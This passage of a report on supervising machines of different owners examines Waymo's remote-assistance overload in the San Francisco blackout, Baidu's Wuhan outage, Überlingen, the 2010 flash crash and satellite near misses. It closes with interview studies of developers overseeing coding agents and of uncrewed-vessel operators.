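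The letters describe training and assessment mainly in terms of single requests. Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request, retests them every six months, and judges them on correctness and handling time. Tesla's assistants can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them one. Shifts range from 12 hours at Aurora to under eight hours at May Mobility, which gives ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked. These arrangements may make assistants very good at handling a request from one car, but they give them little reason, and at Tesla no means, to look at the car next to it.

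### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the electric utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account of what followed in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in driverless cars.

Traffic lights started to fail around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and for the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm the company began calling some of them back because its own facilities had lost power. At a dark signal, however, a car sometimes sends a request to an assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. At about 5 pm these requests rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed, leaving cars waiting at junctions in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55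 pm and started parking the cars or calling them back to depots. Mission Local (2025) quotes a public announcement of the suspension from shortly after 7 pm. Service resumed the next day in most of the city.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

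The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives the city's account in its summary of a March 2026 hearing. It reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches Waymo's percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars. At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency responders, the people best placed to report that a car was blocking a fire engine. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for a response.

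Observers at first suspected different causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that mobile networks had also failed, which could have cut cars off from their assistants. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Waymo's account mostly supports Koopman's view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small and had not yet adapted them to a large one. Each request was sensible for the car that sent it, but there were more than the staff could answer.

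Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. At the hearing, its representatives also said they had given hotline staff more training and created a kind of triage for operational problems. They declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, although the company had published the worldwide totals for both two weeks earlier.

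### A queue of stationary cars

A simple model shows how a rise in requests can bring a fleet to a standstill. Its numbers are invented, because the companies keep the real request rates secret. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 70 helpers, and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the helpers can give 140 answers a minute in total. A car stops when it sends a request and drives on when it gets the answer.

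Suppose that each moving car sends a request every six minutes on average. If M cars are moving, M/6 requests arrive per minute. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 167 requests a minute, more than the helpers can answer, so a queue forms. Cars in the queue send no further requests, however, so the queue stops growing once the moving cars send only as many requests as the helpers can answer:

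M/6 = 140, so M = 840, and 1,000 − 840 = 160 cars stand still.

At any moment, 70 of those cars are getting an answer and 90 are waiting for one. If each moving car sends a request every two minutes instead, then

M/2 = 140, so M = 280, and 1,000 − 280 = 720 cars stand still.

The average length of a stop is the number of stationary cars divided by the number of answers per minute. With 160 stationary cars and 140 answers per minute, it is 160/140 minutes, or 69 seconds.

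| A moving car sends a request every | Answers per minute | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 49 | 24 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 95 | 48 | 30 seconds |
| 6 minutes | 140 | 160 | 1 minute 9 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 140 | 440 | 3 minutes 9 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 140 | 720 | 5 minutes 9 seconds |

The helpers keep up as long as the cars leave at least about 6 minutes and 40 seconds between requests. If requests come more often, the number of stopped cars climbs steeply while the helpers' output stays the same. A manager who tracked answers per minute, or the time spent on each answer, would see identical figures with 160 cars stopped and with 720. To see the difference, the manager would have to watch the queue or the incoming requests. Waymo's new alert monitors incoming requests, which is a form of population-level monitoring within one company.

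In the model, about 200 helpers could answer every request immediately when cars send one every two minutes, but 200 cars would still be stopped while they got their answers. Marking the blackout area works better if it brings the cars back to one request every ten minutes, because the original 70 helpers are then enough and only 48 cars are stopped.

Withdrawing cars also works well. Suppose the company takes 500 of the 1,000 cars off the road while each moving car is sending a request every two minutes. The helpers can still keep 280 moving, so the number standing still falls from 720 to 220. Zoox describes a similar policy in the letters to Markey. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Withdrawal requires getting the surplus cars out of traffic, which is difficult once they are stuck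 in it.

The model illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate what happened on the evening of the blackout. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, the figure of 70 assistants is a worldwide count from two months later, and nobody outside Waymo knows how often the cars sent requests.

### Helping one car at a time

The model also relies on any car being able to drive off once it has its answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, saw that this was false in San Francisco, where pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he argues that clearing such a jam may require someone to free particular cars before others, or several together. This is difficult if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system.

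To illustrate the objection, suppose three cars are stopped in line at a dark junction and one helper spends 30 seconds on each. If the helper starts with the front car, the cars leave after 30, 60 and 90 seconds, an average stop of one minute. If the helper starts at the back, no car can move until the front one gets its answer, so all three stop for 90 seconds. By then the rear car's answer is a minute old, and the car may have to send another request.

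When the helpers are already at their limit, repeated requests reduce the number of cars they can release. If a quarter of the answers in the model went to cars that could not use them, the helpers would release 105 cars a minute instead of 140. With each moving car sending a request every six minutes, M/6 = 105, so 630 cars would be moving and 370 standing still, compared with 160 standing still before. Smith similarly speculated that poor methods of sorting and reassigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a staff shortage would cause, but also considered two other explanations, a loss of wireless contact and cars that rejected every suggestion.

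Waymo's account and Smith's objection lead to different remedies. If the problem was the number of requests, reducing them will mostly prevent it. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. If cars blocking other cars made the problem much worse, a person or program also needs to be able to see the whole junction and decide which car goes first. The triage system may partly do this, but Waymo has not disclosed how it ranks problems. A system that prioritises a car in front of a fire station might not detect that another car further up the street is keeping it there.

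Other incidents suggest that fewer requests would not be enough. Two weeks before the blackout, three Waymos got stuck on a San Francisco street. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the person filming thought that two of them had hit each other and a third could not get past. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymos caught in the city's holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Advice about lanes and paths cannot help a car with a flat battery, but someone watching the whole fleet could have seen many batteries draining in the same few streets and pulled those cars out earlier.

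Smith also argued that a Waymo may deserve a lower rating on the industry's scale of automation if, while waiting for help, it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Waymo confirmed in a filing a month later that cars requesting help at dark traffic signals wait for it. Aurora wrote in its letter that if no assistant responds, its trucks perform a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway. A fleet that follows such a rule can still overload its assistants, but the waiting vehicles are less likely to block the road.

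### The mass stoppage in Wuhan

The largest known stoppage in China also left cars in live lanes, though probably for a different reason. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan. The police received the first reports at 8:57 pm and went out with company staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved.

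*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger who was stranded on an elevated ring road. Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car mentioned a "network issue", and the car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. The journey took nearly two hours instead of 20 minutes. The police reported no injuries, but videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

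Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and the company's central system was a more likely cause than the driving software. If so, the remote assistants in Wuhan probably could not reach the cars, whereas those in San Francisco could not keep up. More assistants or better triage would not have helped in Wuhan, where the cars would have needed a way to get off the road by themselves.

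### Regulators who act on whole fleets

Remote assistance also fails when a car makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, as may have happened on California's freeways in autumn 2026. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents of Waymos in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more of its cars drove into coned-off lanes.

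California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated intrusions into active construction zones were an imminent hazard (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The department also cited a Waymo that appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and the new bar will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company also temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets and recalled all 4,488 cars because they had entered closed lanes and did not always stay stopped when police officers directed traffic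 by hand.

The department saw a pattern across many trips and could act on every Waymo in the state at once. A remote assistant, who sees one car for a few seconds, can do neither. But the department acted only after weeks of incidents, and its remedy was to remove the cars from the freeways.

Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-entry zone for driverless cars. Every company must direct its cars out of the zone within two minutes of receiving the order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds. An official can clear several companies' cars from a street without knowing how any of them works. In a blackout like San Francisco's, though, some cars could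 not obey the order because they would be unable to move.

After the Baidu outage in Wuhan, China's government suspended new permits for the whole industry. According to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026), the suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, and local governments had to strengthen their safety reviews. Fortune (2026) adds that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter more cities. Competitors therefore have a direct interest in how well each other's fleets perform, even if their cars never encounter each other.

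There is much less evidence about different companies' robotaxis obstructing each other. The clearest cases are the two in Austin in October and November 2026, while better-documented jams, such as those in San Francisco and Wuhan, involved a single fleet. Part of the reason may be that the companies were slow to share the same streets. Another reason is how they report stoppages, which California's regulator defines as two minutes or more during which a car cannot proceed without outside help. If a Waymo and a Zoox blocked each other, each company would record its own car's stop. Someone would have to match the two records by time and place to find that they were one event, and Waymo treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential, though it made an exception for the blackout figures. The regulator had also asked whether other companies' cars stopped in the same way that night, and Waymo's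 reply covered only its own fleet.

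## Accidents and near misses between systems of different owners

After a fatal accident, investigators can combine the records of both sides in a single timeline, which the robotaxi companies' separate stoppage reports do not provide. Such a record exists for a mid-air collision in 2002, and regulators assembled a comparable one for a stock market crash in 2010. For encounters between satellites, only the operators' statements are available. For encounters between ground robots of different companies, the evidence is mostly bystanders' videos and spokespeople's comments on them.

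### Two airliners over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airline's Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Bahraini operator's cargo Boeing with two pilots approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks other aircraft by their radio signals. When a collision threatens, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The units in the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

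Each crew flew its own aircraft, but a Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart, under an agreement that covered this part of German airspace. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, one controller was doing all the traffic control work. The other had gone to rest, a night-time habit that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode with no visual conflict warning and turned off the telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The backup telephone was faulty. Three colleagues, one of them a controller, were in the room because of the technical work, but the controller on duty did not know their tasks. He spent most of the last five minutes before the collision handling a late Airbus approaching another airport.

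| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe. |
| 116 to 47 | Karlsruhe's controllers telephone Zurich eleven times without getting through. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller notices the conflict and starts telling the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. |
| 32 | An alarm sounds in Zurich, but nobody in the room hears it. |
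| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller is dealing with the Airbus and misses the report. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no official function on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

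Either source of instructions alone would probably have prevented the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's order, although late, would still have done so if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS advisories would also have worked if both crews had followed them. Each called for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have separated at 50 feet a second. Allowing five seconds for the crews to react, they would have been about 1,500 feet apart when their paths crossed. Combining the two sources caused the collision, much as the combination of two systems caused the block between the robots in the hospital corridor.

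TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. These two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate, so they never met the conditions for a reversal.

The crews' choices reflected the instructions they had received. The Boeing operator based its training on American guidance, which clearly told pilots to follow an advisory. The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Elsewhere, its rules left the choice to the pilot.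 BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

Karlsruhe's controllers were the closest thing to a cross-owner supervisor that night. They saw the conflict more than a minute before Zurich did, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach that controller. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the BFU thought this would have confused everyone and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

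Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. Code7700, a training site for pilots, reports that ICAO has since adopted this priority. BFU also asked the Swiss regulator to keep at least two controllers on active duty at Zurich at all times, and one more when the centre handled approaches to Friedrichshafen, the airport the Airbus was heading for. It also recommended telephones that reroute calls when the main system is off, and a conflict alarm that sounds until somebody acknowledges it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide, the Swiss company running the centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management. After the accident, a bereaved father killed the controller.

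A clear order of precedence did not remove the problem entirely. In 2013 Swiss investigators reported on another incident in which a crew followed TCAS at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. The two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. BFU had also recommended transmitting advisories automatically to the controller's screen. In 2002 a controller could learn of an advisory only from a crew's radio call, and so could contradict it without knowing.

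### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs interact much faster than airliners, and in far larger numbers. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large American investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. These contracts are futures, agreements whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were active in the same market.

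About 250 firms traded the E-Mini between 2 and 3 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, and each firm supervised its own programs. Exchanges watched their own markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated futures and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated shares, although prices in one market quickly affect the other.

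The joint behaviour began with a setting in the investor's program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A program with this setting sells faster when volume rises, even if the rise comes from fast traders passing the same contracts among themselves. The setting still looks cautious, because a seller who makes up a small share of a busy market should not move the price much.

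An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. Then

volume this minute = 10,000 + 0.09 × k × volume last minute.

As long as 0.09 × k is less than 1, the volume settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09k).

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Volume per minute | Contracts the program sells per minute |
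|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The number of lasting buyers is the same in every row. A supervisor who saw only the seller's log would have found the program keeping to its 9 per cent, and one who saw only a fast trader's log would have found a firm promptly reselling whatever it bought. In their final report, the staffs of the two regulators warned that a market with heavy trading is not necessarily liquid. In a liquid market, people can trade without moving the price much.

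MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the regulators' account as two liquidity crises, one in the E-Mini and another in individual shares. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down. At 2:45 pm, 13 minutes after a large sale began, the futures exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. No person decided on the pause, and it did not apply to shares, some of which then traded at absurd prices.

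That day the two agencies could say only that they were reviewing "unusual trading activity", in a joint statement (SEC, 2010). Nearly two weeks later they published preliminary findings. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the SEC had analysed data on over 19 billion shares and on quotes for more than 7,800 securities for these findings. The final report took almost five months.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, soon objected to this explanation, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were little more than 1 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume. The timing also raises a doubt, because the firm that FOW described kept selling until 2:51 pm, when the price was already recovering. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the E-Mini on that day and others by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before anyone could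 accept. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute. The explanations are compatible, because a market already thinned by false orders would have reacted more strongly to a large sale. Neither the orders nor the sale would have mattered as much if the fast traders had kept buying.

The main reforms did not depend on settling the cause of the crash. In June 2010 the SEC approved *circuit breakers*, which paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Like the thirty-second limit in the hospital corridor, they responded to a dangerous state whatever its cause. Each pause applied on every US exchange at once, unlike the futures exchange's five-second stop. When the final report appeared, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said it reaffirmed the importance of steps already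 taken (ThinkAdvisor 2010). Regulators later replaced the circuit breakers with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices.

### Satellites that can both move

Satellite operators usually have days to prevent a collision, but no central authority, such as an exchange or control tower, directs them. In late August 2019, the US Air Force warned that the European Space Agency's (ESA) Earth observation satellite Aeolus might come too close to Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. SpaceX was lowering Starlink 44 through Aeolus's altitude to test how to take a satellite out of orbit. The Air Force tracked both satellites and issued warnings, while each operator commanded only its own satellite.

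*SOS SOS SOS* (2019), an article by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August and that SpaceX did not plan to act. By Thursday evening the estimated probability of a collision had risen above 1 in 10,000, the level at which ESA considers moving a satellite. On Sunday ESA decided to move Aeolus. The satellite began firing its thrusters at 10:14 UTC on Monday, 48 minutes before the predicted encounter, and the two satellites passed safely.

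ESA and SpaceX described their contact differently. Holger Krag, then head of space safety at ESA, told Forbes that SpaceX had replied that it would not act, so "it was at least clear who had to react". SpaceX said that both sides had agreed on Wednesday that no manoeuvre was necessary, when the estimated collision probability was about 1 in 50,000. According to its statement in ROOM (2019), the estimate later rose to 1.69 in 1,000, but a fault in the company's paging system kept the operator on call from seeing messages about the increase. SpaceX said that if the operator had seen them, the company would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

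The two accounts are consistent if SpaceX's reply on Wednesday applied only to that day's risk. By SpaceX's own figures, the risk then grew about 85-fold, to 17 times ESA's threshold, while ESA was still relying on that reply. The reply was still useful because it also told ESA what Starlink 44 would do. If two satellites are due to reach the same point at the same moment, raising one by 300 metres makes them miss by 300 metres, but raising both by 300 metres leaves them on course to collide. ESA could therefore solve the problem alone as long as Starlink 44 stayed on its expected path.

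SpaceX promised to correct the paging fault. ESA called for automated collision avoidance to replace email exchanges it considered "archaic", according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*. GeekWire quotes ESA's warning that the manual process would become impossible as the number of satellites grew. In *Predicted near miss between Aeolus and Starlink 44* (2019), ESA also expected more close approaches between two working spacecraft, rather than between a spacecraft and debris, which does not change course on its own.

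Automation can make this worse when only one side has it. In spring 2021, OneWeb was raising a newly launched satellite through the altitude of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which can choose avoidance manoeuvres by themselves. After a US military warning, SpaceX switched off automatic avoidance on one Starlink satellite to make its path predictable, so that OneWeb could plan a manoeuvre around it. OneWeb's head of government affairs publicly criticised SpaceX's approach and put the distance between the satellites at about 60 metres. SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission that there had been no close call, that the collision probability had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre, and that the two companies had coordinated successfully.

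NASA had removed that uncertainty for its own spacecraft a few weeks earlier, through a March 2021 agreement under which Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's stay on course. This is federated governance on a very small scale, and it binds only NASA and SpaceX. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with existing operators. The launch company, CAS Space, replied that it always chose launch times to avoid known objects, and that the encounter would have happened almost 48 hours after the rocket released its satellites, long after the launch mission had ended. By then responsibility had presumably passed to the satellite's operator, so a warning sent to the launch company would have gone to the wrong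 organisation.

### A delivery robot and a robotaxi

The December 2024 collision between a Serve robot and a Waymo car in West Hollywood is still the best documented physical encounter between ground robots of different companies. Serve's remote supervisor was responsible only for the robot, and the car carried no passenger. Waymo's spokesperson told TechCrunch that the robot had paused at the kerb and then driven into the turning lane just as the car entered the junction. The two systems may have wrongly predicted each other's movements during the pause. A robot that is correcting its line looks much like one that is waiting, and a turning car's software could reasonably predict that a stationary object will stay still. This is a guess, because neither company has published its records of those seconds.

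Serve said none of its robots had collided with a robotaxi before. The companies announced no changes to either machine afterwards, and no authority required any.

The three-way deadlock in Austin in October 2026 shows more about the setting than about supervision. According to 快科技, parked cars lined both sides of the street, and Austin was the only city in the world where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all ran robotaxi services. Waymo had about 250 cars there, Zoox had joined in March, and Tesla's Cybercab had opened to the public only in September. Herger points out that developers trained these cars to cope with erratic human drivers, but other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. A few days later, according to Alvarez, the Cybercab caught between two Waymos was still showing its passenger the message "Arriving soon".

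An accident in Tallinn in the same month caused more harm, although only one of the two vehicles was automatic. A delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a city bus braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that the city's transport company accused the robot of leaving the scene. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that Starship, which operated the robot, replied that its data showed the robot waiting in a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Starship said that night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the position of the signals had led the robot to misread the light. It routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated.

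Starship could do this immediately and on its own because the fault was in one machine. When two companies' yielding rules cause a deadlock, each company can blame the other's rule. Access to data also mattered in the Tallinn dispute, since the bus company could describe what its driver saw, but only Starship had the record of where the robot went.

### Sight, authority and time

| Case | Who could see the whole | Who had authority over both sides | Time available |
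|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Karlsruhe saw the aircraft converge. Nobody on the ground saw the TCAS advisories. | The Zurich controller, until TCAS issued advisories. After that the rules conflicted. | About two minutes from Karlsruhe's alert, 36 seconds from the TCAS advisories |
| Crash of May 2010 | Nobody at the time | Nobody across shares and futures. The futures exchange could stop its own market. | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale to the pause |
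| Aeolus and Starlink 44 | ESA. SpaceX's operator missed the later warnings. | Nobody | Five days from ESA's first contact with SpaceX |
| Waymo and Serve | Nobody, as far as the companies have said | Nobody | Probably a few seconds |

Authority over both systems did not guarantee safety and was not always necessary for it. The Zurich controller had command of both aircraft but did not know that a second source of instructions was active, and the aircraft collided. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the controller lacked epistemic access more than causal power. Nobody had authority over both Aeolus and Starlink 44, but they passed safely. ESA needed enough time, control of one satellite and a reliable idea of what the other would do.

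Lines of contact were broken or missing in three of the four cases. Zurich's telephones were off, SpaceX's pager did not deliver the messages, and Serve's supervisor had no known way to reach Waymo during the encounter. These failures, and the failure of Waymo's hotline in the San Francisco blackout, suggest that an emergency line between owners needs a backup, regular tests and someone on duty to answer it. That would cost much less than a new supervisory post, but it helps only when people have at least a minute or two to talk.

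When there is less time than that, people have to do the useful work beforehand. Nobody could have arbitrated between TCAS and the controller in 36 seconds, but someone comparing the Tupolev's manual with the Boeing's training material could have found the contradiction months earlier. The five-second pause in E-Mini trading worked because people had chosen its trigger in advance. For robots that meet at a kerb, a cross-owner supervisor might help more by comparing the companies' yielding rules than by watching the junction.

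Investigators can establish what people did, but not whether such a person would have prevented these accidents. The case for one more person is good at Überlingen, where BFU thought that a simple and timely instruction could have resolved the conflict if the controller had noticed it earlier. A second controller watching the upper airspace would probably have noticed it, but that person would have worked in the same centre under the same rules. A third set of instructions in the last half minute, from a supervisor above both airlines and the control centre, might have added to the confusion, as BFU feared an emergency broadcast would.

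These cases also do not show how often such conflicts happen. They became known because people died, because markets briefly lost a great deal of money, or because somebody had a camera. Conflicts that a controller or an on-call engineer settled quietly rarely produce a public report, so human supervision looks less effective than it is. Minor blockages that nobody filmed are also missing, which makes the machines look more reliable. Serve's first collision with a robotaxi cannot be used to estimate a collision rate, because the companies have not published how often such machines meet.

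## Interviews and surveys: the work of supervisors and the norms people expect

People who quietly settle conflicts between machines can still describe in interviews what they did. Researchers have interviewed developers who oversee software agents, operators of uncrewed vessels, remote drivers, and the shop staff and street workers who deal with delivery robots. Most of these people work with one owner's systems. Several also spend part of their day telephoning, warning or making way for people outside their organisation. Someone supervising systems with different owners would have to do this much more often.

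### Overseeing software agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu held hour-long interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who use agents that plan and carry out programming tasks by themselves. Twelve used agents every day, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers described four forms of oversight.

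| Form of oversight | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions, limited the agent's permissions and listed things it must never delete | They knew little about how the agent worked |
| Planning with the agent | Drafted a plan together, split the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves | They could not tell how much detail the agent needed |
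| Monitoring during the work | Glanced at the agent's log and stopped it if it ran unusually long | An agent that had gone astray seldom recovered, and its stated reasons could be confidently wrong |
| Review afterwards | Compared the old and new code, ran tests and asked for corrections | The code was unfamiliar, and every correction required another review |

The developers seldom watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result and reject it if it was bad. Dhanorkar and colleagues caution that longer tasks may need closer monitoring. A supervisor of vehicles can't undo a collision afterwards, so that job would depend more on watching and preparation. Preparation is harder when somebody else controls the settings, even if that person works for the same company. One developer had to ask another team to install the agent and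 believed this team had also chosen the model.

Developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which they shortened in four ways. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and changes for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because the agents produce more code than people can review thoroughly.

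Relying on tests is risky when problems arise from how systems interact. The hospital robots with opposite passing rules, for example, would pass every test with their own make. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is also a problem, because a cross-owner supervisor would usually be unfamiliar with other companies' systems and could end up taking this shortcut routinely.

One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when their answers matched. How much this check helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and about one in 80 shared answers is wrong. If both run the same model and fail on the same questions, they always agree, and one in ten shared answers is wrong. A supervisor who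 compares two owners' systems would need to know whether both owners bought the same software.

Responsibility to other people made at least one developer stricter. This developer read and approved every line of code for larger systems because colleagues' decisions in meetings depended on exactly how the code worked.

### Operating uncrewed vessels

Operators of uncrewed vessels also have to deal with strangers at sea. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) studied how people in a remote control centre make decisions about these vessels. Lynch first reviewed the literature and identified seven influences on such decisions: decision aids, trust, transparency, teamwork, the division of tasks, accountability and situation awareness. Lynch then used the *perceptual cycle*, a psychological model in which people's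 experience shapes their expectations, their expectations guide what they do and where they look, and what they find changes their expectations.

Lynch first applied the model to the crash of a Watchkeeper surveillance drone at West Wales airport. The drone failed to register ground contact and automatically abandoned the landing, but the crew missed the small alert on another display. Air traffic control had told them that the drone had touched down, and when the video then showed grass beneath it, they concluded that it had landed beside the runway. A pilot cut the engine, and the drone fell from 40 feet and glided into a tree. The crew had about six seconds to decide. Their simulator offered about 71 emergencies, while the system had 760 possible failures and alerts. In Lynch's analysis, the message from air traffic control probably strengthened the crew's mistaken belief. A call from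 another organisation can therefore do harm if the listener interprets it according to a mistaken view of the situation.

For the next part of the thesis, Lynch interviewed seven operators of uncrewed vessels and four experts on developing such vessels. Six of the operators had an average of 288 hours' experience, and the seventh had far more. Everyone considered the same imaginary task, in which a vessel surveys a stretch of coast in parallel lines while an operator supervises from a control centre.

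Lynch sorted what participants said into 956 references. Just over half concerned information from the outside world, such as displays and weather, about a third concerned actions, and the rest earlier knowledge. Communicating with other people, or using what they said, accounted for 99 references, and standard procedures accounted for four. These counts are only a rough guide to the work, because Lynch asked participants whether they would communicate with anyone. Also, two people who coded a sample of the transcripts agreed on only 68 per cent of it at first, and on 80 per cent after discussion.

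The participants' stories are more informative than the counts. One participant had radioed coastguards in Belize and Dominica to tell them what the vessel was doing. The same crew kept well clear of recreational yachts off Dominica because they did not know how the people on board would react to an uncrewed vessel. They also met fishermen in canoes without radar reflectors or the transponders that larger vessels use to report their position. Another participant described a surveyor talking in the operator's ear and asking for changes to improve the data. The same person said that operators get used to an alarm that always sounds and may stop checking whether anything is wrong.

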